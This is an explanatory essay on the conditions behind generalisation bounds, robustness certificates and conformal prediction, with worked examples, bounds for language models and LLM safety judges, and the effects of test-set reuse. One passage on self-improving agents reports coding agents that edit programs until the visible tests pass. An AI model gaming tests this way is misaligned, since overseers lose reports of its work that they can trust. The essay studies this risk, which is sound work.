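# The assumptions behind generalisation bounds and robustness guarantees for learned models

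## What does a guarantee about a learned model promise?

A learned model is a rule for making predictions that a computer program has fitted to examples. Spam filters and systems that read handwritten digits work this way. Anyone who relies on such a model wants to know how it will perform on cases outside the data its developers had, and researchers can offer two kinds of theorem. A generalisation bound limits the model's average error on new data in terms of its error on data already in hand. A robustness certificate guarantees that the model's output will not change when someone alters the input within stated limits. Generalisation bounds come from statistical learning theory, which began in Russia in the 1960s and, according to von Luxburg and Schölkopf's *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), became widely popular in the 1990s. Robustness certificates are more recent.

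Generalisation bounds and robustness guarantees all have the form "if A, then B". B is the number or assurance that people quote. A is the set of conditions that must be true for the guarantee to hold, whether or not they appear in the theorem.

### The basic terms

An example is a pair: an input X, such as an email, and a label Y, such as "spam". Learning theorists assume that a single probability distribution P, the data distribution, governs how often each pair occurs. They do not need to know P, and the standard theory puts no restriction on its shape, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf stress. If P were known, learning would be trivial, because a formula would give the best possible model. The input does not have to determine the label with certainty. People who sort email by hand make mistakes, and some inputs are compatible with more than one label. For example, a person who is 1.80 metres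 tall could be male or female.

A loss is a number that measures how bad one prediction is. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Other losses weigh mistakes by their consequences. Seldin's university textbook *Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of a fire alarm for a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. A missed fire then costs 1,500 times as much as a false alarm. A limit on how many mistakes such an alarm makes is therefore a poor guide to what they will cost, and a guarantee for one loss does not carry over to another.

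Risk is a model's expected loss on a fresh example from a given data distribution P. With the 0–1 loss, it is the probability of a mistake. Nobody knows P, so people can't compute the risk, but they can compute the measured error, or empirical risk, which is the average loss over the n examples they have. The measured error can be worthless as an estimate of risk if the model was trained on those examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new case the label of the most similar stored case, normally makes no mistakes on its own training data, because every stored case is its own nearest neighbour. Developers therefore set aside a held-out test set, which they use only to measure error.

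Examples are i.i.d., short for independent and identically distributed, if each is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf call independence "a rather strong assumption". They say that digits handwritten by many different people plausibly satisfy it, but that chemical compounds with known medical effects do not, because laboratory tests are expensive and chemists choose carefully which compounds to test. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption, which requires only that every ordering of the data be equally probable. Cards from a shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent, because each card dealt changes the odds for the rest.

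The last term is δ (delta), the probability the user is willing to accept of being misled by an unlucky sample. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, which is 95% when δ = 0.05.

### Hoeffding's inequality and a worked example

Suppose a fixed model makes 500 errors on 10,000 fresh test examples. Its measured error is 5%. How high could its risk be?

Each test example yields a loss of 0 or 1. If the examples are i.i.d. and played no part in choosing the model, those losses behave like 10,000 flips of one biased coin whose chance of heads is the unknown risk. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 how far an average of this kind is likely to stray. Write R for the risk and R̂ for the measured error. For any margin ε greater than zero, and any loss that stays between 0 and 1,

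P(R − R̂ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε turns this into the usual form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is √(2.996 / 20,000) = 0.012, so the risk is at most 6.2%. This one-sided version limits the risk only from above. A two-sided version replaces 1/δ with 2/δ and places the risk between 3.6% and 6.4%.

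The size of the test set affects the upper limit on the risk much more than the confidence level does. The table gives this limit for a measured error of 5%.

| Test examples | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| 1,000 | 8.9% | 10.9% |
| 10,000 | 6.2% | 6.9% |
| 100,000 | 5.4% | 5.6% |

The proof uses two of the conditions, independent examples and bounded losses. Seldin takes the total amount by which the observed losses fall short of their expectation, multiplies it by a positive number λ and exponentiates the result. By Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds a threshold with probability at most its mean divided by that threshold), it is then enough to bound the mean of this exponential, which is a product of n factors, one for each test example. If the examples are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means. Without independence,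 this step is not justified and the proof cannot continue. Because each loss lies between 0 and 1, each factor has a mean of at most e^(λ²/8). Choosing λ = 4ε gives the tightest bound, e^(−2nε²).

Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, makes the "if A" part an explicit input. He assumes that some function γ(λ) limits the logarithm of the mean exponential of the gap R − R̂, and derives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

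R ≤ R̂ + the smallest value over λ of (γ(λ) + ln(1/δ)) / λ.

For n independent losses between 0 and 1, the function γ is λ²/(8n), which gives Hoeffding's formula. Other assumptions about the data give other functions and other margins. The derivation is the same few lines each time, so any doubt about the resulting number comes from the choice of γ.

The 95% is a probability over the random draw of test examples, because the risk of a fixed model is a fixed number. If a thousand teams each drew their own 10,000 examples and tested the same model, we would expect at most 50 of them to report a limit below the true risk. No team could tell from its own data whether it was one of the 50. Seldin compares this to flipping a fair coin 1,000 times and seeing only heads, which can happen and leaves the person who sees it with no remedy.

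### What the 6.2% depends on

For a count of mistakes the requirement of a bounded loss takes care of itself. Five other conditions do not.

1. The test examples are fresh. Neither they nor near-copies of them were in the training data.
2. The draws are independent. Fifty photographs of each of 200 patients make 10,000 files, but they carry much less evidence than photographs of 10,000 patients.
3. All the test examples come from one distribution. Hoeffding's inequality in fact tolerates independent draws from several distributions, but the limit then applies to the average of several risks, and "the risk" no longer names a single quantity.
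4. Nobody used the test set to choose the model.
5. The people who deploy the model use it on data from that same distribution.

The fourth condition is easy to break without noticing. Seldin describes a developer who tests a nearest-neighbour classifier and dislikes the result. The developer then trains a neural network (a model built from many layers of simple adjustable units), tests it on the same data and keeps it because it scored better. The network's score is now biased in its favour, even though the file is still called "test set". The developer needs new data, or a correction for having chosen between the models using the old data.

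A trained model can be treated as "fixed" when it is evaluated on a test set independent of its training set. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a doctoral thesis, describes how the proof works. One first proves the limit for an arbitrary model chosen in advance, then substitutes the model that training produced. Because the test set played no part in training, the limit holds just as if the model had been chosen before the test data were drawn. Bounds that use the training data to judge the model cannot rely on this independence, so they must add a term to account for the selection of the model.

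Independence is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a hospital draws 10,000 records at random from its archive, without repeats. The draws depend on each other, as with the cards, but Hoeffding showed that the same formula still limits the model's average error over the archive. The dependence even helps, because if the sample so far contains too many hard cases, the remaining records contain too few, and later draws tend to pull the average back. Exchangeability alone is not enough, though. If one coin flip is copied 10,000 times, every ordering of the copies is equally probable, but their average is always 0 or 1, even if the coin is fair.

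The fifth condition is the only one that the mathematics does not use. If the model moves to another hospital, the statement about the old distribution remains true, but it does not apply to the patients the model now serves. The theorem then no longer supports using the model there, and nothing in the calculation will show this. Seldin names this condition, together with i.i.d. sampling, as the assumption behind everything in the first six chapters of his book.

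### Certificates are about every input in a set

A robustness certificate is a proof that a model gives the same output for an input x and for every input in a stated set around x. This set is called the perturbation set, and it often consists of all inputs within a distance ε of x.

Interest in such proofs grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to change a model's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes certifiable robustness as the study of classifiers whose prediction is "verifiably constant within some set around x". This definition involves no average and no data distribution. A model with a risk of 6.2% can still fail on any particular input that an attacker picks, provided such inputs are rare under P. A certificate rules out a change in the prediction near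 one input, but it does not measure how often the model is wrong. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the extreme example of a classifier that assigns the same class to everything, which has a certificate at every input but low accuracy.

Some certificates carry a probability. One widely used method classifies many copies of the input with random noise added. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) states that if the procedure returns a class and a radius, then robustness within that radius holds with probability 1 − α. Here α plays the same role as δ, but the randomness comes from a different source. The person who runs the procedure generates the noise and can ensure that the draws are independent, whereas nobody has that control over the patients who come to a hospital.

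### Stated, dropped and unstated conditions

Conditions differ in how visible they are to someone who meets the guarantee for the first time, and three grades are worth separating.

Some of a guarantee's conditions are stated in the theorem itself. The hold-out theorem in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* explicitly requires that the test examples be i.i.d. draws and independent of the training set. A reader can at least ask whether these conditions are met, but Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, hold that nobody can verify such assumptions even in principle. An appendix to *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) goes beyond stating the assumptions by listing where the proofs use i.i.d. sampling. It adds that for other kinds of data the results are "baseline guarantees rather than direct deployment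 guarantees".

People sometimes quote a theorem without all of its conditions. The course notes in NYU Tandon's *PAC learning primer and error bounds* (2022) include a theorem that, given enough examples, "with probability at least 1−δ" the measured error of every model in a finite set lies within ε of its risk. The theorem doesn't state how the examples must be drawn, but its full proof is "Hoeffding + union bound", and Hoeffding's inequality requires independent draws. A remark underneath adds that the result holds whatever the data distribution. This is correct in that the distribution can have any shape, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the result holds for any data at all. Such omissions are ordinary practice more than carelessness. The slides of University of Washington's *Deep Learning Generalization* introduce i.i.d. sampling under the heading "Assumption" and list several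 ways in which real data violate it (doctors test patients because of their symptoms, for instance). They then leave the assumption out of every later theorem while repeating "with probability 1 − δ" each time. Specialists supply the missing assumption from habit, but someone who copies one of those theorems into a report on a medical device doesn't have that habit.

Unstated conditions appear in neither the theorem nor the surrounding text, usually because they hold in the setting where researchers work. Cullen and colleagues found one such condition in how researchers commonly describe the certified distance, as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. That description is right only if the model has classified the original input correctly, which researchers can check on labelled benchmark data. A deployed model has no such label, so the certificate measures the distance to the nearest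 input with a different output. An attacker may already have altered the original input so that the model misclassifies it, in which case a valid certificate guarantees that the wrong output stays the same within the certified distance.

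## Which conditions does a generalisation bound use, and where?

The 6.2% limit in the worked example relied on a test set that the developer had kept out of training. People with few labelled examples would rather train on all of them and get a guarantee from the same data. This is harder because training selects a model that suits those examples, so its measured error is misleadingly low. The simplest remedy is to count the models that training could have selected and widen the margin to match.

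### The bound for a finite class of models

Suppose the training program always returns a model from a finite list H. *Basics of generalization theory*, a textbook chapter on deep learning, gives the standard proof of a bound on that model's risk.

For a single model h picked from the list without looking at the data, the expected loss on each training example is the risk R(h), because every example comes from the distribution P. The measured error R̂(h) is the average of n such losses, so its expectation is also R(h). This step requires the examples to be identically distributed, but they could depend on each other in any way.

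The measured error on a particular sample can still be far from the risk. By Hoeffding's inequality, it falls short of the risk by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of examples. This step needs independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1. If losses had no upper limit, one case in a million could have a loss large enough to make up most of the risk, and most samples would not contain that case.

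The next step extends the inequality to the whole list. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. Hence

P(R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ ε for at least one h in H) ≤ |H| e^(−2nε²).

The bound does not require the models to be independent of each other. If similar models go wrong on the same samples, the sum overstates the probability that at least one goes wrong, which makes the bound looser but still valid. However, the list must be fixed before anyone sees the data, because Hoeffding's inequality applies only to models chosen in advance.

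Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The chapter, by its own description "a bit sloppy with constants", gives a larger constant, but its proof yields this formula. The inequality holds for every model in the list at once, so it holds for the model that training returns, whatever the training method.

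R(h) is the error rate users will see only if they use the model on data from P. As with a separate test set, the proof does not establish that they will.

A developer can easily break the rule about fixing the list in advance by training a model first and then declaring that H contains only this model. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the margin shrinks to the one for a separate test set. If the model is a lookup table that stores the label of every training example and gives a wrong answer to everything else, its measured error is zero, but its risk is close to 100% when inputs rarely repeat. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the formula would put that risk at no more than 1.2%.

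Including every candidate model in the list widens the margin only a little, because the list's length enters the formula only through its logarithm. With the same n and δ, the margin is 1.2 percentage points for one model, 1.4 for two and 2.2 for a thousand. The same correction applies when a developer uses one test set to choose between a nearest-neighbour classifier and a neural network, provided the developer settled on both before testing either.

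Neural networks have real-valued parameters, so in principle there are infinitely many possible networks. *Basics of generalization theory* describes two ways to work with a finite number instead. The first is to round every parameter to 8 bits, which leaves at most 2^(8p) different networks with p parameters. The second is to cover the space of possible parameters with a finite number of representative networks, which also requires that networks with nearly equal parameters have nearly equal losses.

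### Counting bits instead of models

The finite-class bound divides the failure probability δ equally among the models on the list, but a developer can divide it unequally. The developer gives each model h a weight w(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allows h to exceed its limit with probability δ·w(h). By the union bound, the probability that any model exceeds its limit is still at most δ. In the bound for h, ln(1/w(h)) replaces ln|H|, so the list can be infinite.

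A code is a convenient source of weights. Suppose a decoding program can rebuild each model from a string of bits, and no model's string is the beginning of another's. If a model with a string of k bits gets the weight 2^(−k), a theorem called Kraft's inequality ensures that the weights add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model then satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

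In *Some Generalization Theory* (2017), McAllester proves a variant with the same k ln 2 term that is tighter when the measured error is small. The table shows how much the simpler formula adds to the measured error at δ = 0.05.

| Description of the model | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.19 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 bits | 1.86 | 0.059 |
| 1 million bits | 18.6 | 0.589 |
| 8 million bits | 52.7 | 1.67 |

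A network with a million parameters at 8 bits each, which is small by current standards, takes eight million bits to describe. Even with a million training examples, the bound limits its error rate only to the measured error plus a margin of 167%. Such a bound is vacuous, because an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway. The network may well be accurate, but the bound provides no evidence of that. For the margin to stay below 100%, the description must be shorter than about 2.9 bits per training example.

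The decoding program now takes the place of the list, and the developer must choose it before seeing the data. Otherwise the developer could train a network of any size and then write a decoder that turns the single bit 0 into that network. The bound applies only to the model that the decoder rebuilds. As *Basics of generalization theory* points out, if compression changed the model, the original has no guarantee unless someone shows that the two have similar losses on every possible input, not only on the training set.

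Compression matters because the size of the class is a poor guide to how large networks behave. McAllester cites experiments from 2016 in which leading image-recognition networks easily learned random labels, and the size of a class that can fit any labels gives no useful bound. *Basics of generalization theory* adds an example by Nagarajan and Kolter in which the class is still too large when it contains only the classifiers that training could produce. A linear classifier absorbs random noise from its training set as well as the signal, and still predicts new cases well. For almost every training set, the same algorithm would have produced a second classifier from an equally probable sample, and this one also predicts new cases well but misclassifies the original training set. So nobody can prove that measured error and risk are close for every classifier in the class, even though they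 are close for the trained one. Deleting the noisy parameters removes this problem.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, concludes that the success of networks with more parameters than data needs no new theory. He argues that bounds of this kind and the related PAC-Bayes bounds describe it rigorously. He recommends keeping a flexible class with "a soft preference for simpler solutions that are consistent with the data". A code expresses this preference by giving complicated models long descriptions without excluding them.

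### PAC-Bayes and algorithmic stability

Researchers have many other ways to replace ln|H|. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) sorts the resulting bounds by their assumptions about the data and the training algorithm. Two families of bounds are important here.

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the single trained model with a probability distribution over models. The developer fixes one distribution, the prior, before seeing the data, and may choose a second distribution, Q, in any way after training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL replaces ln|H| in the bound. It is the average, over models drawn from Q, of the logarithm of Q's probability divided by the prior's, and it is small if training has moved little from the prior. In the version that *Basics of generalization theory* gives, the average risk of models drawn from Q exceeds their average measured error by at most √((KL + ln(2n/δ))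 / (2(n − 1))), with probability at least 1 − δ. If the prior is uniform over the list H and Q picks one model with certainty, KL equals ln|H|, which gives the finite-class bound with a slightly larger margin. The theorem still assumes i.i.d. examples and bounded loss, and the models must still be used on the same distribution. The prior, rather than the list, must now be fixed in advance. The proof needs this condition to exchange the order of two averages, one over possible samples and one over the prior, so that it can treat each model as fixed while the sample varies. McAllester shows why the method suits neural networks. If the prior is random noise with a standard normal distribution and Q adds the same noise to the trained parameters, KL is half the sum of the squared parameters, so their number no longer matters. But the bound applies to the noisy networks on average, not to the trained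 network itself.

Algorithmic stability is a property of the training method. An algorithm has stability β if deleting any one training example changes the resulting model's loss, on any input, by at most β. For a loss between 0 and 1, Bousquet and Elisseeff proved in 2002 that R ≤ R̂ + 2β + (4nβ + 1)√(ln(1/δ) / (2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound uses no list or prior, but the proof still assumes independent examples from one distribution and a bounded loss, and the step from theorem to application is unchanged. In addition, β must shrink faster than 1/√n as the data grow. If β is 1/n, a million examples give a margin of 0.6 percentage points at δ = 0.05. The nearest-neighbour classifier with the 0–1 loss fails this condition, because deleting an example can turn the answer on that example from right to wrong, which changes the loss by 1, the largest possible amount. Researchers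 therefore usually prove stability for smoother losses.

### A disputed bound for image classifiers

Most non-vacuous bounds for neural networks apply to compressed or randomised networks. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) claim to have one for large networks exactly as trained. The data are the 1,281,167 labelled photographs in the ImageNet training set. The method divides the space of possible images into 200 regions and computes a margin from the number of training images in each. The bound requires i.i.d. images, a bounded loss and a division that depends on neither the network nor the training set. With randomly placed regions, the upper bounds on the error of 30 published networks lie between 40% and 56%, at 95% confidence. One of the largest networks, a RegNet with 645 million parameters, has a bound of 42.2%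 and a test error of 11.8%.

The theorem cannot be right as it stands. Its margin depends on how the images fall into the regions, not on the network, and with the random regions it is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks. The theorem explicitly allows the model to depend on the training set, so it would apply to a lookup table that stores the label of every training image and labels any other image "goldfish". This table has a measured error of zero, so its risk should be at most 36.7%. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes of similar size, so the table would misclassify about 99.9% of new images.

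The proof holds the trained model fixed and then wrongly treats the training images as fresh independent draws, even though the model depends on them. The argument is valid for a model chosen without the training images, but then Hoeffding's inequality gives a far smaller margin. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, it would limit the RegNet's risk to 12.3% at the same confidence, if nobody had used those images to choose the network. When a paper computes a bound from training data and lists only i.i.d. data and bounded loss as assumptions, a reader should check whether the bound includes a term for how the model was selected.

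### Documents and tokens

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. The usual loss is the negative logarithm, in bits, of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. Two conditions of the finite-class bound fail here. Neighbouring tokens depend on each other, and the loss has no upper limit because the probability given to the actual token can be arbitrarily close to zero.

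Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) published the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They counted a whole document as one example, so only the documents had to be independent. They bounded the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing, which kept every token's probability from coming too close to zero. The bound also required a short description of the trained model, so they trained a network with the design of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, so that a short list of numbers recorded everything it had learned. They had to fix the design, the random starting point and the coding scheme before seeing the documents, and the result applies to further documents from the same source.

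The resulting upper bound on the share of wrongly predicted tokens was 96.41%, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The bound on the loss was 12.12 bits, compared with 15.62 for guessing. When Lotfi and colleagues trained the network in the normal way, its validation loss was only 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76 bits, which is vacuous because guessing does better. The theorem thus proved that the compressed network had learned something that carries over to new documents, although it often wrote ungrammatical text. It gave no useful guarantee for the better, normally trained network.

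Seven months later, in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted each token as an example. This raised n to 1.2 trillion for Amber, their largest text collection. They replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, which allows tokens to depend on each other as long as each deviation from the expected loss averages zero given the text so far. The larger n allowed longer model descriptions, so they used a published version of Meta's LLaMA2 models with 2 bits per parameter. The limit on wrongly predicted tokens was 47.50% for the model with 7 billion parameters and 58.26% for the one with 70 billion, and the limits on the loss were 4.28 and 6.39 bits. The larger model predicts better, but its limits are higher because its description is longer. By the formula above, 2 bits per parameter add roughly 20 percentage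 points to its limit on wrongly predicted tokens and only 6 to the smaller model's.

Using tokens changed what the bound limits, which is now the average loss when the next token is redrawn after each context in the data. The bound does not cover new contexts, such as a new question from a user. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different tokens can follow most contexts, so a model cannot do well on redrawn tokens by memorising. They also estimated this loss for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is evidence that the loss is worth limiting, but the bound does not guarantee the correlation. The restriction to existing contexts matters less in antibody design, where biologists start from known sequences and change them one position at a time. As before, the coding scheme must not depend on the text. The bound holds for LLaMA2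 even though Meta did not disclose its training data, because the description includes the entire model.

### Language models as judges

Companies also use language models to judge whether another model's answers are safe. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) derive bounds for five such judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each example consists of a prompt, a response from the supervised model (the generator), and a label of safe or unsafe for the pair. The examples must be independent draws, which several responses to the same prompt would not be.

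Developers adapt existing judges to new safety guidelines, so Lamb and colleagues leave the original judge unchanged and describe only the adaptation, which they compress severely. In one configuration, the adaptation of a judge with 8 billion parameters takes 80 bits. On BeaverTails, a collection of 300,567 labelled pairs, their most compact method gives upper bounds of 16.9% to 22.6% on the judges' error rates. Adaptations by LoRA, a common method, take 0.8 million to 28 million bits there, and their bound is 100%. But the compact method's error on test data is 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's.

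The bounds are non-vacuous even on the smallest collection, which has 792 pairs. It is less clear whether they are tighter than a bound from a held-out test set. With 80 bits and 792 examples, the simple description-length formula gives a margin of roughly 20 percentage points. Setting aside 160 of the examples for testing would give a margin of about 10 points by Hoeffding's inequality, but would leave fewer for training. Lamb and colleagues use a tighter bound than the description-length formula, and they argue that a test set gives little insight into why a judge generalises.

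The original judge adds nothing to the 80 bits because it counts as part of the decoder. This is valid only if the labelled pairs played no part in its training. The authors write that they know of no such overlap, which is weaker than having ruled it out. If the judge had memorised some of the pairs, its measured error would be too low for the same reason as the lookup table's, and this would not show up in the formula.

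The paper is more explicit than most about what must stay the same between certification and use: the generator's weights, its decoding settings (the rules for picking tokens from the predicted probabilities), its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the distribution of prompts. The prompts may include attempts to trick the generator, and one of the four collections consists entirely of them, but the mix must stay the same. The operator controls the first three items and often has good reason to change them, for instance when a better generator comes out, while users choose the prompts. After a change in any of these conditions, the operator must run the judge on newly labelled pairs and recompute the bound.

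## What if the examples depend on each other, change over time or react to the model?

The bounds described so far require independent examples from one distribution and a list of candidate models that was not adjusted to the data. Records from hospitals, stock exchanges and roads often break at least one of these conditions. Statisticians can handle each failure, but the resulting guarantee may have a wider margin, need an extra assumption, or apply to a long-run average instead of the next case.

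### Images from the same patient

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 10,000 images, 100 from each of 100 patients, and measures an error of 5%. Images of one patient share the same anatomy and often the same scanner, so the classifier tends to get them right or wrong together, and the 10,000 losses are not independent. If the patients are independent, averaging the loss over each patient's images gives 100 independent numbers between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to these with n = 100. The margin is √(2.996 / 200) = 0.122, ten times the 0.012 for 10,000 independent images. The upper limit on the risk is therefore 17.2% instead of 6.2%.

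This limit applies to new patients from the same source as the 100. If some patients have more images than others, the limit is on the average over patients, which can differ from the average over images. The developer must also split the data by patient, because the model can do well by recognising a person whose images are in both the training and test sets, and averaging does not correct for that.

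Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which all of a patient's images have the same loss. Survey statisticians measure the similarity of losses within a group with a correlation r. They then multiply the variance that the overall average would have if the losses were independent by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the group size. With 100 images per patient and r = 0.1, this factor is 10.9, so the 10,000 images carry about as much information as 920 independent ones. But r is estimated from only 100 patients, and the resulting confidence interval is approximate, unlike the one from Hoeffding's inequality.

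Time series have no such groups, because each observation can depend on all the earlier ones. *Robustness and Generalization* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) gives the example of a robot's trajectory and extends its generalisation bound to Markov chains, in which the past affects the next observation only through the present one. Mixing conditions are more general. They require the dependence between two stretches of a series to fade as the gap between them grows, so that a proof can cut the series into well-separated blocks and treat these as nearly independent examples. If weather readings stay correlated for two weeks, for instance, ten years of hourly data contain 87,600 readings but only about 130 two-week blocks with two-week gaps between them. A proof must also assume how fast the dependence fades.

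### Choosing between models on one test set

Developers can also create dependence by letting test results guide their choice of model. For example, 1,000 classifiers might each attach a random but permanent label, "yes" or "no", to every possible input. Each has a risk of 50%. A developer tests them on the same 1,000 examples, half of which are "yes", and keeps the best. The expected test accuracy of the best of k such classifiers on n examples is at most 0.5 + √(ln k / (2n)), which is 55.9% here. The best classifier's test accuracy is typically about 55%.

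For a single model and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin on 1,000 examples is 3.9 percentage points. Applied to a winner with a measured error of 45%, it gives a limit of 48.9%, which is below the true risk. By luck, about seven of the 1,000 classifiers will have a measured error more than 3.9 points below their true risk, and the winner will be one of them. Seldin compares this to selecting an archer for a competition by a single trial shot. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's eye. The finite-class bound accounts for the selection by widening the margin to 7.0 points, which raises the limit to 52.0%, above the true risk.

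That correction no longer works if the developer uses the scores to build new models. Suppose the developer reverses the answers of every classifier that scored below 50%, then lets all 1,000 vote. Each voter is now right slightly more than half the time on the test set, and the majority is right on about 79% of the test examples but only half of new ones. The developer could not have listed this vote before seeing the scores, so a valid list must include the votes from all 2^1000 possible patterns of reversals. The margin is then 59 points and the limit on the risk is 80%, which is higher than the 50% risk of guessing. Counting only the 1,001 models tested would give a margin of 7 points and a limit of 28%, well below the true risk of 50%.

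The same reasoning applies to programs that improve themselves. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* mentions coding agents that edit a program until the visible tests pass, and describes such choices as a "selection layer that can itself overfit". The paper proves that, for i.i.d. data, a standard guarantee of learnability survives self-modification if and only if a fixed limit applies to the richness of everything the agent could reach under its own rule for accepting changes. As with the vote, looking only at what the agent did reach is not enough. The proposed safeguard accepts a change only if it improves the score on independent validation data by a set margin and keeps the class of possible models below a size limit.

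*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to keep using a test set after its results have influenced the developer. The developer cannot see the held-out examples and instead submits models to a program, which compares each model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the difference is below a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the training score, which tells the developer very little about the held-out examples. If the difference is larger, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, and this uses up part of a fixed budget. Because of the noise, no single held-out example has much effect on the answers, so models built from the answers cannot fit those examples closely. This applies algorithmic stability to the choice of model. Dwork and colleagues tested the method on random labels, which no model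 can predict better than chance. An ordinary holdout set suggested an accuracy above 60%, while the reusable one gave about 50%. The method requires the held-out examples to stay hidden, so it cannot protect a public benchmark that anyone can download.

In practice, developers seem to overfit their test sets much less than the voting example would suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Participants repeatedly checked their models against one set of held-out data, and the organisers used another set only once, for the final ranking. Comparing the two sets of scores gave little evidence of substantial overfitting. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for two heavily used benchmarks. Accuracy fell, but the models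 that did best on the old images generally did best on the new ones too, and gains on the old images came with gains at least as large on the new. If reusing the old test images had caused the fall, the gains should have been smaller on the new ones.

A likely reason is that real models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) found that image classifiers agree in their mistakes far more than independent classifiers would, so testing a thousand of them gives many fewer than a thousand independent chances for one to score well by luck. All this evidence comes from people improving models by hand or with modest automation. It is less reassuring when a program tries many thousands of variants against one score, and it does not address benchmark contamination, in which test examples get into the training data.

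### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's single prediction into a set of values that contains the true one with a chosen probability. It assumes only exchangeability, so it is a useful example of what happens when data drift. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a model that predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital.

1. Fit any model to the training data.
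2. Take n other patients, the calibration set, and compute a score for each. The usual score is the absolute difference between the actual and the predicted stay.
3. Choose the miss rate α that is acceptable, sort the scores and find the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new patient, report every value within q days of the prediction.

With 99 calibration patients and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 2.5 days and the model predicts 6 days, the interval runs from 3.5 to 8.5 days.

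Exchangeability is needed only to prove the interval's coverage, which is the probability that it contains the true value. If the 99 calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. With probability 90% it is among the lowest 90, in which case the interval contains the actual stay. The proof doesn't assume a particular distribution, bounded losses or an accurate model, though a poor model gets wide intervals. If no two scores are equal, the coverage is also below 91%.

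The example of one coin flip copied 10,000 times showed that Hoeffding's inequality needs more than exchangeability. Conformal prediction's guarantee still holds in that example because its probability covers the calibration set and the new case together, and the new case would be another copy. In *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, Vovk (2025) uses a theorem of Bruno de Finetti to relate exchangeability to the i.i.d. assumption. An endless exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone first picked a distribution at random and then made i.i.d. draws from it. For the copied coin, the two possible distributions are "always heads" and "always tails". The equivalence fails for finite data, such as a shuffled pack of cards. Vovk also reviews a result by Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman that the stronger i.i.d. assumption allows only a limited improvement on conformal prediction.

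The 90% is an average over both patients and calibration sets. Coverage could be 95% for nine-tenths of patients and 45% for the rest, and a particular calibration set may give coverage below 90%. For i.i.d. data with continuous scores, a bound quoted in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) implies that the average difference between 90% and the coverage after 99 calibration cases is at most 6 percentage points.

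### Slow drift

If hospitals discharge patients earlier each year, old and new patients are not exchangeable. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, calculated how much coverage this can cost. In their version, the developer gives each calibration case i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, usually a higher one for recent cases, and q becomes a weighted quantile of the scores. The weights must not depend on the data. Let Z be the whole sequence of cases, including the new one, and let Z^i be the same sequence after the new case and case i trade places. The coverage is then at least

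1 − α − Σ w̃_i · d(Z, Z^i),

where w̃_i is w_i divided by (1 + the sum of all weights). The symbol d stands for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If the data are exchangeable, trading places changes nothing, every distance is 0 and the usual guarantee returns. For independent cases, d(Z, Z^i) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

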